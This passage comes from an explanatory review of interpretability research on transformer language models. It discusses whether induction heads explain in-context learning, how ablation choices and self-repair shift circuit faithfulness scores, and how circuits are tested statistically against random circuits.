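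A small ablation effect can also mean that other heads have compensated for the ablated ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated each model's five strongest induction heads, which removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured gain, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which the paper attributes to compensation. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, which leaves fewer heads to compensate but doesn't rule compensation out.

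Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three new models of about 3 billion parameters. One had a conventional design, one had grown during training by duplicating layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. But removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one, so the importance of induction heads also depends on a model's design and training.

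Their position-by-position results help explain the split. The increase in loss from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing through the text. The token-loss difference subtracts late loss from early loss, so it mostly cancels the first increase and captures the second. In the conventional model, removing function-vector heads harmed even later predictions more than removing induction heads did. Induction heads can therefore have the largest effect on the token-loss difference without being the most important heads for predicting later tokens.

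### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads could still be necessary during training. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. They speculated that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

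Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a related test by weakening the training signal for copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they left out of the training loss every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens, which removed 31.7% of all tokens from the loss. This model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

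The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, like the "Cairo" example. The model with less copying averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some tasks, the right answer can appear in the prompt by chance as the answer to another example. After the researchers excluded such examples, the model with less copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The model with less copying still developed function-vector heads, and they still mattered.

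These results are good evidence that this kind of few-shot learning doesn't require a strong, sudden rise in induction. They don't show that a model could learn this way without any induction, since some induction remained and accuracy was low in both models. The main comparison also used one training run for each method, although extra runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

The token-loss difference, by contrast, jumped early in training in the ordinary model but got worse over time in the model with less copying. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models had similar scores. The early jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect mostly copying.

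### A circuit for labelling sentences

Some few-shot tasks do require copying, because the answer is one of the labels in the prompt. Gao and Gao studied this case in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts contain up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and one of two arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model must then label a new sentence. In Qwen, the proposed mechanism works as follows:

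1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write each example sentence's class (pleasant or unpleasant) into the vector at its label. That position now holds both the class and the label.
2. At the final arrow, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers look for labels stored with the same class and copy them.
4. A signal that some label has already repeated turns on this lookup. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favor neither label.

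The circuit also includes the negative heads that oppose the most recent label. Gao and Gao describe the readers as, in effect, induction heads that match a class instead of an exact token, which is close to the approximate matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed. But the usual test on repeated random tokens may not find the readers. In Llama, the sixteen heads that scored highest for ordinary induction counteracted the readers, and removing those sixteen heads increased the margin by about 1.

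The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which for single-token labels equals the logit difference. To test whether the circuit is enough, Gao and Gao kept only its heads at the final arrow and applied resampling ablation to all the others there, using prompts with the same two labels. Everything at earlier positions ran normally. The test therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. These are the margins for Qwen, worked out from the reported changes:

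| Heads kept at the final arrow | Symbol labels (such as foo and bar) | Rare-word labels (such as zorp and quil) |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 circuit heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 circuit heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarize the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin. The table uses resampling, which gives 49% for symbol labels and 59% for rare words. Mean ablation over matched prompts gives 60% and 77%. Random sets of 189 heads did no better than random sets of 79, so keeping more heads doesn't by itself explain the result.

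The 189-head circuit includes 110 heads that the researchers found later using ordinary words as labels. Its margin exceeds the intact model's because the heads it leaves out mostly lower the margin. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by the size of the gap between the circuit and the model, so this excess makes the circuit less faithful. With symbol labels, the gap is 0.89 for the 189 heads, 0.28 for the 79 heads and 0.69 when no heads are kept. The larger set is enough to produce the right answer, but it prefers that answer more strongly than the intact model does.

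The paper also tests completeness differently from Wang and colleagues. It calls the circuit complete because removing the remaining heads from the layers where the mechanism operates no longer hurts performance. It also checks the groups on new prompts, where removing twenty readers worsened performance by 0.74 and removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. Neither experiment compares the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both, which is the test Wang and colleagues used and the IOI circuit failed.

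On minimality, Gao and Gao say that their circuit is not sparse. No single reader is necessary, and removing any one head in Qwen lowers the margin by at most 0.14. They attribute this to each head's limited output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, and in practice dozens contribute. Limited output can't be the whole reason, though, because amplifying three readers did not make up for removing the other seventeen. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which removes other heads first and might show that more of the 189 are needed.

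Llama and SmolLM3, with their own sets of 163 and 122 heads, also matched or exceeded their intact margins on these labels. The same types of parts appear in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao limit their account to choosing between labels for short sentences, and exclude instruction following and longer tasks.

### How much of the 2022 claim survives

The claim is best supported for small attention-only models and for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it, by the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens. Removing induction heads from these models eliminates most of that difference. Even there, the claim covers only which heads matter, not whether they work by the textbook mechanism.

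A weaker version of the claim holds for models with roughly 345 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads contribute more than function-vector heads to the token-loss difference, and at a billion parameters most of the early rise in that difference comes from copying. This doesn't establish that induction heads are responsible for most of the benefit of context, because the token-loss difference largely excludes the contribution of heads that help equally throughout a text.

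The claim that induction heads explain few-shot learning in general is probably wrong for models above a billion parameters, if an induction head is defined as one that copies repeated random tokens. Function-vector heads matter more, and models with much weaker induction can still learn from examples to produce new answers. The broader idea of matching something similar and copying what followed fits tasks whose answers are labels in the prompt, as Gao and Gao's readers show. The largest model in any of these ablation studies has 20 billion parameters, so the claim remains an extrapolation for the largest current models.

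## How the score changes with the ablation and the prompts

The 79-head circuit that Gao and Gao found in Qwen scored higher under mean ablation than under resampling. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied how choices like this affect faithfulness scores, mostly on the IOI circuit. They found that seemingly minor choices can change the same circuit's score from above 100% to below 0%.

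### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment in terms of six choices. The right-hand column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they measured the faithfulness of the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons or smaller units | Heads |
| What kind of part to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
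| What to put in its place | Zero, a mean, a resampled activation or noise | Mean |
| Where in the text | All token positions or chosen ones | Chosen ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt | Remove |
| Which set of parts | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The last two choices combine into four tests. In a normal run, removing the circuit's information should destroy performance, while removing the information in the rest of the network should preserve it. In a run on an altered prompt, restoring the circuit's original activations should bring performance back, while restoring those of the rest of the network should not.

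Two of these tests measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but they are not equivalent. If a researcher restores the circuit's activations in an altered run, information from the original prompt can pass from the circuit to the output through connections that the circuit omits. If the researcher instead ablates every edge outside the circuit, the information can travel only along the circuit's edges.

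Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies, including those that proposed the circuits for IOI, "greater-than" (predicting a later year than the one given) and "docstring" (completing Python documentation). No two studies made the same six choices, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable. The output measure also varies. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for instance, faithfulness is a distance between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, so a perfect score is 0.

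### One circuit, many scores

In the original test of the IOI circuit, the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the model's. Miller and colleagues kept this measure but varied the ablation and the prompts.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. They call this concerning because this version of the test best represents the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The circuit probably omits connections that lower the score, many of which remain active when only nodes are ablated.

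Blocking unlisted edges raised the score here, which complicates Variengien's explanation of the same circuit's low causal-scrubbing scores. Variengien attributed those scores partly to the blocking of unlisted routes, and Variengien's stricter version of the test, which blocked more routes, scored lower. The effect seems to depend on which routes a test blocks.

Resampling from sentences with three different names gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not edges. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays shows more clearly how resampling can lower scores. When the whole model was mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Resampling always brought in activations from a player of a different sport, and both the fully ablated model and the circuit then got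 0% right, because the false information overwhelmed whatever the circuit contributed. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit.

**Token positions.** The IOI circuit includes each head only at certain token positions. When the researchers included each part of the circuit at every position, the scores fell, even though this left more of the model running. The docstring circuit, by contrast, scored low when they restricted its parts to their listed positions, which suggests that those parts also matter at other positions.

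Wang and colleagues computed the means for their ablation from about seven sentences per template. Faithfulness rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences, presumably because an average over only a few still reflects the particular names in them.

The circuit scored higher when the right answer was the second name mentioned ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it was the first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* offers a possible reason. It traces circuits for individual GPT-2 prompts and finds that they fall into two distinct groups according to name order. Many signals between heads are the same in both groups, but name mover 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In Pythia-160m, the circuits group by the wording of the sentence instead.

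**Averaging.** A researcher can average the logit differences over all prompts and then take the percentage, or take a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Two invented prompts show how far apart the results can be:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a percentage of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
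| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Averaging before dividing gives 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%, while averaging the percentages gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit when they averaged the percentages instead. Averaging the percentages gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers the right name, because dividing by a small number produces a large percentage.

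### What a good average hides

The invented circuit scores 100% by the original method although it is wrong by a full point on both prompts. The real IOI circuit has a similar problem. With the ablation method held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The extreme scores come mostly from small denominators. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The wide middle range is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

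They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise its score may depend partly on very high and very low results cancelling out, and adding or removing heads to improve the average may only make these results cancel out more closely.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to match the model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The greater-than circuit had no significant failures of this kind, so running part of a network alone doesn't necessarily cause large mismatches on single prompts.

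### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

These scores may all be imperfect measurements of a single true circuit. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program, so the algorithm is known.

One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". An attention head does the averaging. One edge runs to this head directly from the input, and the only information on it that the head uses is the position of each token. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

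1. Zero ablation deletes the position information. The head can no longer do its job, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
2. Resampling ablation replaces the information with the same edge's activation on another string. Position 3 is position 3 in every string, so the head receives what it had before. The output doesn't change, and the edge doesn't belong.

Knowing a model's algorithm doesn't settle which circuit is correct, because that also depends on the ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three automated methods for finding circuits on this model and another compiled one. The methods used resampling, or approximations to it, but the researchers compared the results with the circuits that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods fully recovered them. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges, as the third already did, and compared the results of all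 three with the circuits that resampling requires. All three methods recovered those circuits perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next and then select the right one. Mean ablation over sentences from the same template preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit has to do both. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other, and both results can be correct.

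This argument is convincing for the choice of replacement value, but it doesn't cover everything Miller and colleagues found. The number of sentences averaged into a mean and the stage at which someone computes a percentage don't correspond to any natural difference in the task, so scores that depend on those choices are fragile.

### Self-repair

Ablating one part of a model also changes the input to later parts that the researcher did not ablate, and these often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup name movers are the best-known example.

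Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit, leaving out anything it does through later parts of the model. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

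In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair that Wang and colleagues suspected.

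Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to one with 7 billion parameters. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. Ablating the same head could cause almost no compensation on one token and so much on another that the model's prediction improved.

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from heads or MLPs. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the final residual-stream vector by a measure of the vector's size. The output of a head that supports the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left, including the other components' support for the right answer. Rushing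 and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

The size of this effect also depends on the ablation. For one head in Pythia-160m, on the tokens where it mattered most, the rescaling enlarged the remaining signal 91% of the time under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

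More recent measurements confirm that compensation is substantial but differ on its sources. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL compensated for 0.97 logits after zero ablation of ten retrieval heads. Other heads and MLPs, excluding the heads that specialize in suppressing copied tokens, supplied 0.51 of this.

Ahmad and colleagues, who traced the IOI backups to connections that are active all along, found the same pattern in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. As the researchers weakened this signal in steps, 52 of the 81 later units they measured increased their support for the right verdict, roughly linearly. On this view, a standard ablation removes an amount of signal that the researcher didn't choose and that varies between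 prompts, so the measured self-repair varies too. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two groups measured different effects on different tasks.

Self-repair can make necessity tests understate how much a component matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three IOI name movers changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Sufficiency tests can instead overstate what a circuit does, because ablating everything outside it changes the inputs to its heads, which may then contribute more than they do in the intact model.

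Rushing and Nanda are less worried about using ablation to find circuits. A few parts usually matter far more than the others, and they will stand out even if the test underestimates their effects. Borderline parts are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. On a narrow task, the compensation may also be nearly complete, so even an important part can look dispensable.

### The same circuit on other prompts

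Researchers usually find and test a circuit on prompts of one form. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the name "Mary" in IOI sentences, the isolated circuit outscored the model, because the ablation had removed the signal that Mary was also repeated. Restoring that signal required adding 10 edges to the original 110 for prompts with two Marys, and 20 for prompts with three. The circuit's logit difference was then 0.77 times the model's with two Marys and 0.78 times with three. The same 26 heads worked for the original prompts and both variants.

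In a broader study, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that circuits often transfer poorly between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. IOI sentences, for example, could have three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and tested it on related variants. In entity binding, one of the four tasks, the model is given sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what a given box contains.

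| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. A "failure" also needn't be dramatic. Rai and colleagues counted one whenever the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Some failures were large, however. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. (On their scale, 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with everything ablated.)

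Transfer in only one direction could mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or that two different mechanisms overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. Four of them are IOI pairs, with at least one from each model. This result is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' findings, because Rai and colleagues defined circuits by edges and used a wider range of sentences.

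Rai and colleagues also showed that a high score doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit on a dataset made up half of addition problems and half of entity-binding prompts. These are the results for Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
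| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search mostly merged two circuits, although the mixed circuit's scores make it look like one mechanism that handles both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 98% also appear in at least one of the two separate circuits (28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit). The search could also merge two mechanisms within what a researcher regards as a single task, and the researcher couldn't tell from the faithfulness score.

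Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found more consistency when they compared the circuits for different prompts within each of six tasks, at the level of whole heads and MLPs. With one search method, typically 89% of a single prompt's circuit consisted of parts shared by the circuits of most prompts for that task. However, ablating another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of less than one percentage point. Much of the consistency therefore seems to come from parts that the model uses for almost everything.

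The search method affected which parts were in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of the parts that appeared in either, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. Li and Subramani's main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, which is a useful check because the choice of ablation can matter a lot.

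### Choosing and reporting a test

Miller and colleagues advise researchers to match the test to the claim. A circuit made of edges needs an edge-level test, and one that specifies token positions needs a test at those positions. There is no general rule for choosing the replacement value. Researchers should first decide what the circuit has to do, including whether it must work out that a name comes next. They should then pick an ablation that removes the information the circuit must work out and keeps the rest. They should also describe the whole procedure and report the worst cases along with the average.

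Rushing and Nanda suggest limiting self-repair that comes only from unfamiliar activations by avoiding zero ablation, holding the LayerNorm scale at its original value, or ablating particular paths instead of whole parts. These steps don't deal with genuine backups, which are easier to find by removing the main heads first, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does. Adding the heads it found to an IOI circuit that lacked them reduced the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

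Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the prompts before searching for circuits, then finding a separate circuit for each group. Their method groups prompts by which edges matter most on each one. For the seven pairs of variants where circuits failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits also divided clearly, each working on its own variant, compared with two pairs under random grouping. On the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanism changes, which researchers still have to test.

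## Statistical tests against random circuits

A faithfulness score doesn't show whether a random set with the same number of parts would match the model just as well. For example, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a circuit of six attention heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. With every other head switched off, the circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of the sets scored at least as high as the circuit.

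Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, argued that the original faithfulness score for the IOI circuit was hard to interpret without a comparison to random circuits. They devised five statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are the known circuits of compiled models, and the other four come from trained models and perform IOI, induction, greater-than and docstring completion.

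### The greater-than and docstring circuits

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid continuation is a number above 32. They measured the probability difference, which is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small averages 81.7%.

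"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" describes a circuit in which seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. Its test gave the original sentence to the circuit's paths and a sentence with a start year ending in "01" to everything else. The total probability of valid end years exceeded that of invalid ones by 72.7 percentage points, about 89% of the full model's difference. When the two inputs were swapped, the difference fell to −36.6 points, meaning that invalid years were now more probable than valid ones.

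Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. These circuits performed very poorly when they shared no attention heads or no MLPs with the original. Otherwise, they performed better the more parts they shared with it. Shi and colleagues later made this informal comparison systematic.

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer transformer without MLPs. If a Python function takes the arguments "load", "size" and "files", and its docstring has already described the first two, the model should predict "files" next. The researchers who found the circuit resampled every head outside it, and the remaining eight heads predicted the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%.

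The greater-than and induction circuits that Shi and colleagues tested both came from Conmy and colleagues. The first was a simplified version of Hanna and colleagues' circuit, and the second was found by automated search in a two-layer model. The results therefore don't apply directly to the original greater-than circuit or to the textbook account of induction.

### Three strict tests

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only when the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, and the circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

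The null hypothesis of the **equivalence** test is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Shi and colleagues counted them as equally likely if the circuit did better on 40% to 60% of inputs. The test measures how often the circuit does better, not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every input will fail, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest will pass.

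The **independence** test checks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If it does, the rest of the model should be useless for the task on its own. The null hypothesis is that, with the circuit removed, the remainder's score on an input is statistically independent of the full model's score. The test measures the dependence between the two sets of scores, then repeatedly shuffles one set and measures the dependence again. A circuit fails if the shuffled scores rarely show as much dependence as the real ones.

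**Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that every edge in the circuit matters. The researchers removed each edge in turn and measured the average change in the circuit's score. They then needed to know how large a change an unnecessary edge would cause, which the original minimality criterion had left open. They couldn't take unnecessary edges from the circuit itself, since finding those was the aim of the test, so they added some:

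1. Add a random path from the model's input to its output. This produces an "inflated circuit" with at least one new edge, which is presumably useless.
2. Remove one of the new edges and measure the change in score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than, to find the range of changes that useless edges cause.

An edge in the circuit counts as necessary if removing it changes the score more than removing one of these useless edges does at least 90% of the time. The circuit fails if the test rejects the hypothesis of necessity for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

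The test removes one edge at a time, so it can wrongly classify a backup part as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' criterion avoids this by letting the researcher remove other parts first.

### Results of the strict tests

The table gives the verdicts stated in the paper's main text. The caption of the paper's own results table reverses the meanings of the ticks and crosses. Each percentage is the share of inputs on which the circuit outperformed the model.

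| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction because they always score exactly the same as their models, so there are no wins to count.

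The IOI circuit's 24% does not necessarily conflict with the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues found for it, because the two studies used different methods. Miller and colleagues got those scores with mean ablation at the token positions that the circuit specifies, while Shi and colleagues used activations from sentences with other names and did not restrict the circuit to particular positions.

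The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dataset had only 40 passages and dependence is hard to detect in so little data. With enough data, however, the test would reject a circuit that left out even a trivial amount of relevant information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the strict tests are hard to pass, and that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a circuit that should fail.

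It is also doubtful that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The same paper's main text reports that it did, but an appendix states that only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from the useless ones. Even if the main text is right, the test was easy to pass, because removing a useless edge from this small model changed almost nothing.

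To find out how much of each circuit was unnecessary, the researchers removed edges one after another, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Removing more edges from the IOI circuit sometimes improved faithfulness, which they attribute to complications such as the negative name movers.

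### Two flexible tests

The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is not special, so the circuit passes only if that hypothesis is rejected. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison.

The **sufficiency** test asks whether the circuit is more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits. Varying the size of the random circuits makes the test easier or harder. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits outperformed even those with 90%.

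That last result shows that the edges in the IOI and greater-than circuits matter, but not that either circuit comes close to the full model, and both failed the equivalence test. A very large random circuit can do badly because it lacks a few important edges. If a circuit has 50 edges and a random circuit keeps each of the model's edges with a probability of 90%, the random circuit will contain all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). In the IOI and greater-than tests, every missing edge also carried false information from an altered prompt.

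Shi and colleagues suggest a more informative comparison, between the probability that a random circuit of a given size matches the proposed circuit's faithfulness and the probability that it contains the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit really is the part of the model that does the task, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains all of it, so the two probabilities should be equal at every size. They found a broadly similar pattern for the four circuits from trained models, though the induction circuit fit it better than the docstring circuit.

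The **partial necessity** test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, in at least 90% of comparisons. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

Strangely, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit in this test changed the model's behavior more than ablating the entire model did. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

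They concluded that the four circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. A circuit can meet a 90% threshold even if many alternatives are equally good. The jet-classifying circuit, for example, would meet it.

### Choosing the random sets

Many later papers include a random control, but some controls are much harder to beat than others. On the greater-than task, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compared its circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size. The random circuits had a negative average probability difference, but the paper drew them only from parts outside its own circuit, so none could contain a part it had identified as important.

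Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the edges that lead a model to predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but an object or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". In four models, they found circuits with about 2% to 13% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 85%. Random sets of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, so they restored almost nothing. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because few random sets of edges in a large model will include a working path for any particular task.

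In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that finds circuits in GPT-2 small by deleting edges. Khadka checked whether each circuit contained the parts that earlier researchers had identified, whether removing it destroyed the behavior, and whether a random circuit of the same size would do as well. On seven tasks that the program had not trained on, the random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00, where 1 is a perfect match.

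But the program searches only the 3,000 edges, out of about 32,000, that another method ranks as most important. Khadka notes that any large enough set of these edges reaches the target faithfulness, so a random set from this pool would be much harder to beat than one from the whole model. Khadka also compared each circuit with the same number of top-ranked edges, which is a more useful control. The program's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks.

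Beating random circuits also doesn't show that a circuit is as small as it could be. Khadka's program kept 464 edges for the greater-than task, with a faithfulness of 0.98, while an existing search method reached 0.94 with only 84 edges.

Studies of attention heads often choose random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested, because some layers are more important than others. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that removing any five heads from the first layer of some models with about a billion parameters was destructive. A large effect from removing five chosen heads in that layer is therefore weak evidence that those heads are special. For the greater-than task in a Pythia model, by contrast, the important heads were spread over five later layers, and removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

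The result can also depend on which other properties the random sets share with the circuit. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested attention heads that supposedly read images in a vision-language model. In one setting, the chosen heads outperformed all 20 random sets matched to them on both layer and attention to the image, but did not outperform all 20 sets matched only on layer.

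The number of random sets also matters. With 20 sets, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of getting a result at least this good by chance) is 1/21, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) originally used a single random set for each comparison, then repeated one of its experiments with eight more. In OLMo 1B, the results varied by about one percentage point, but in Pythia 1B they depended heavily on which heads were drawn.

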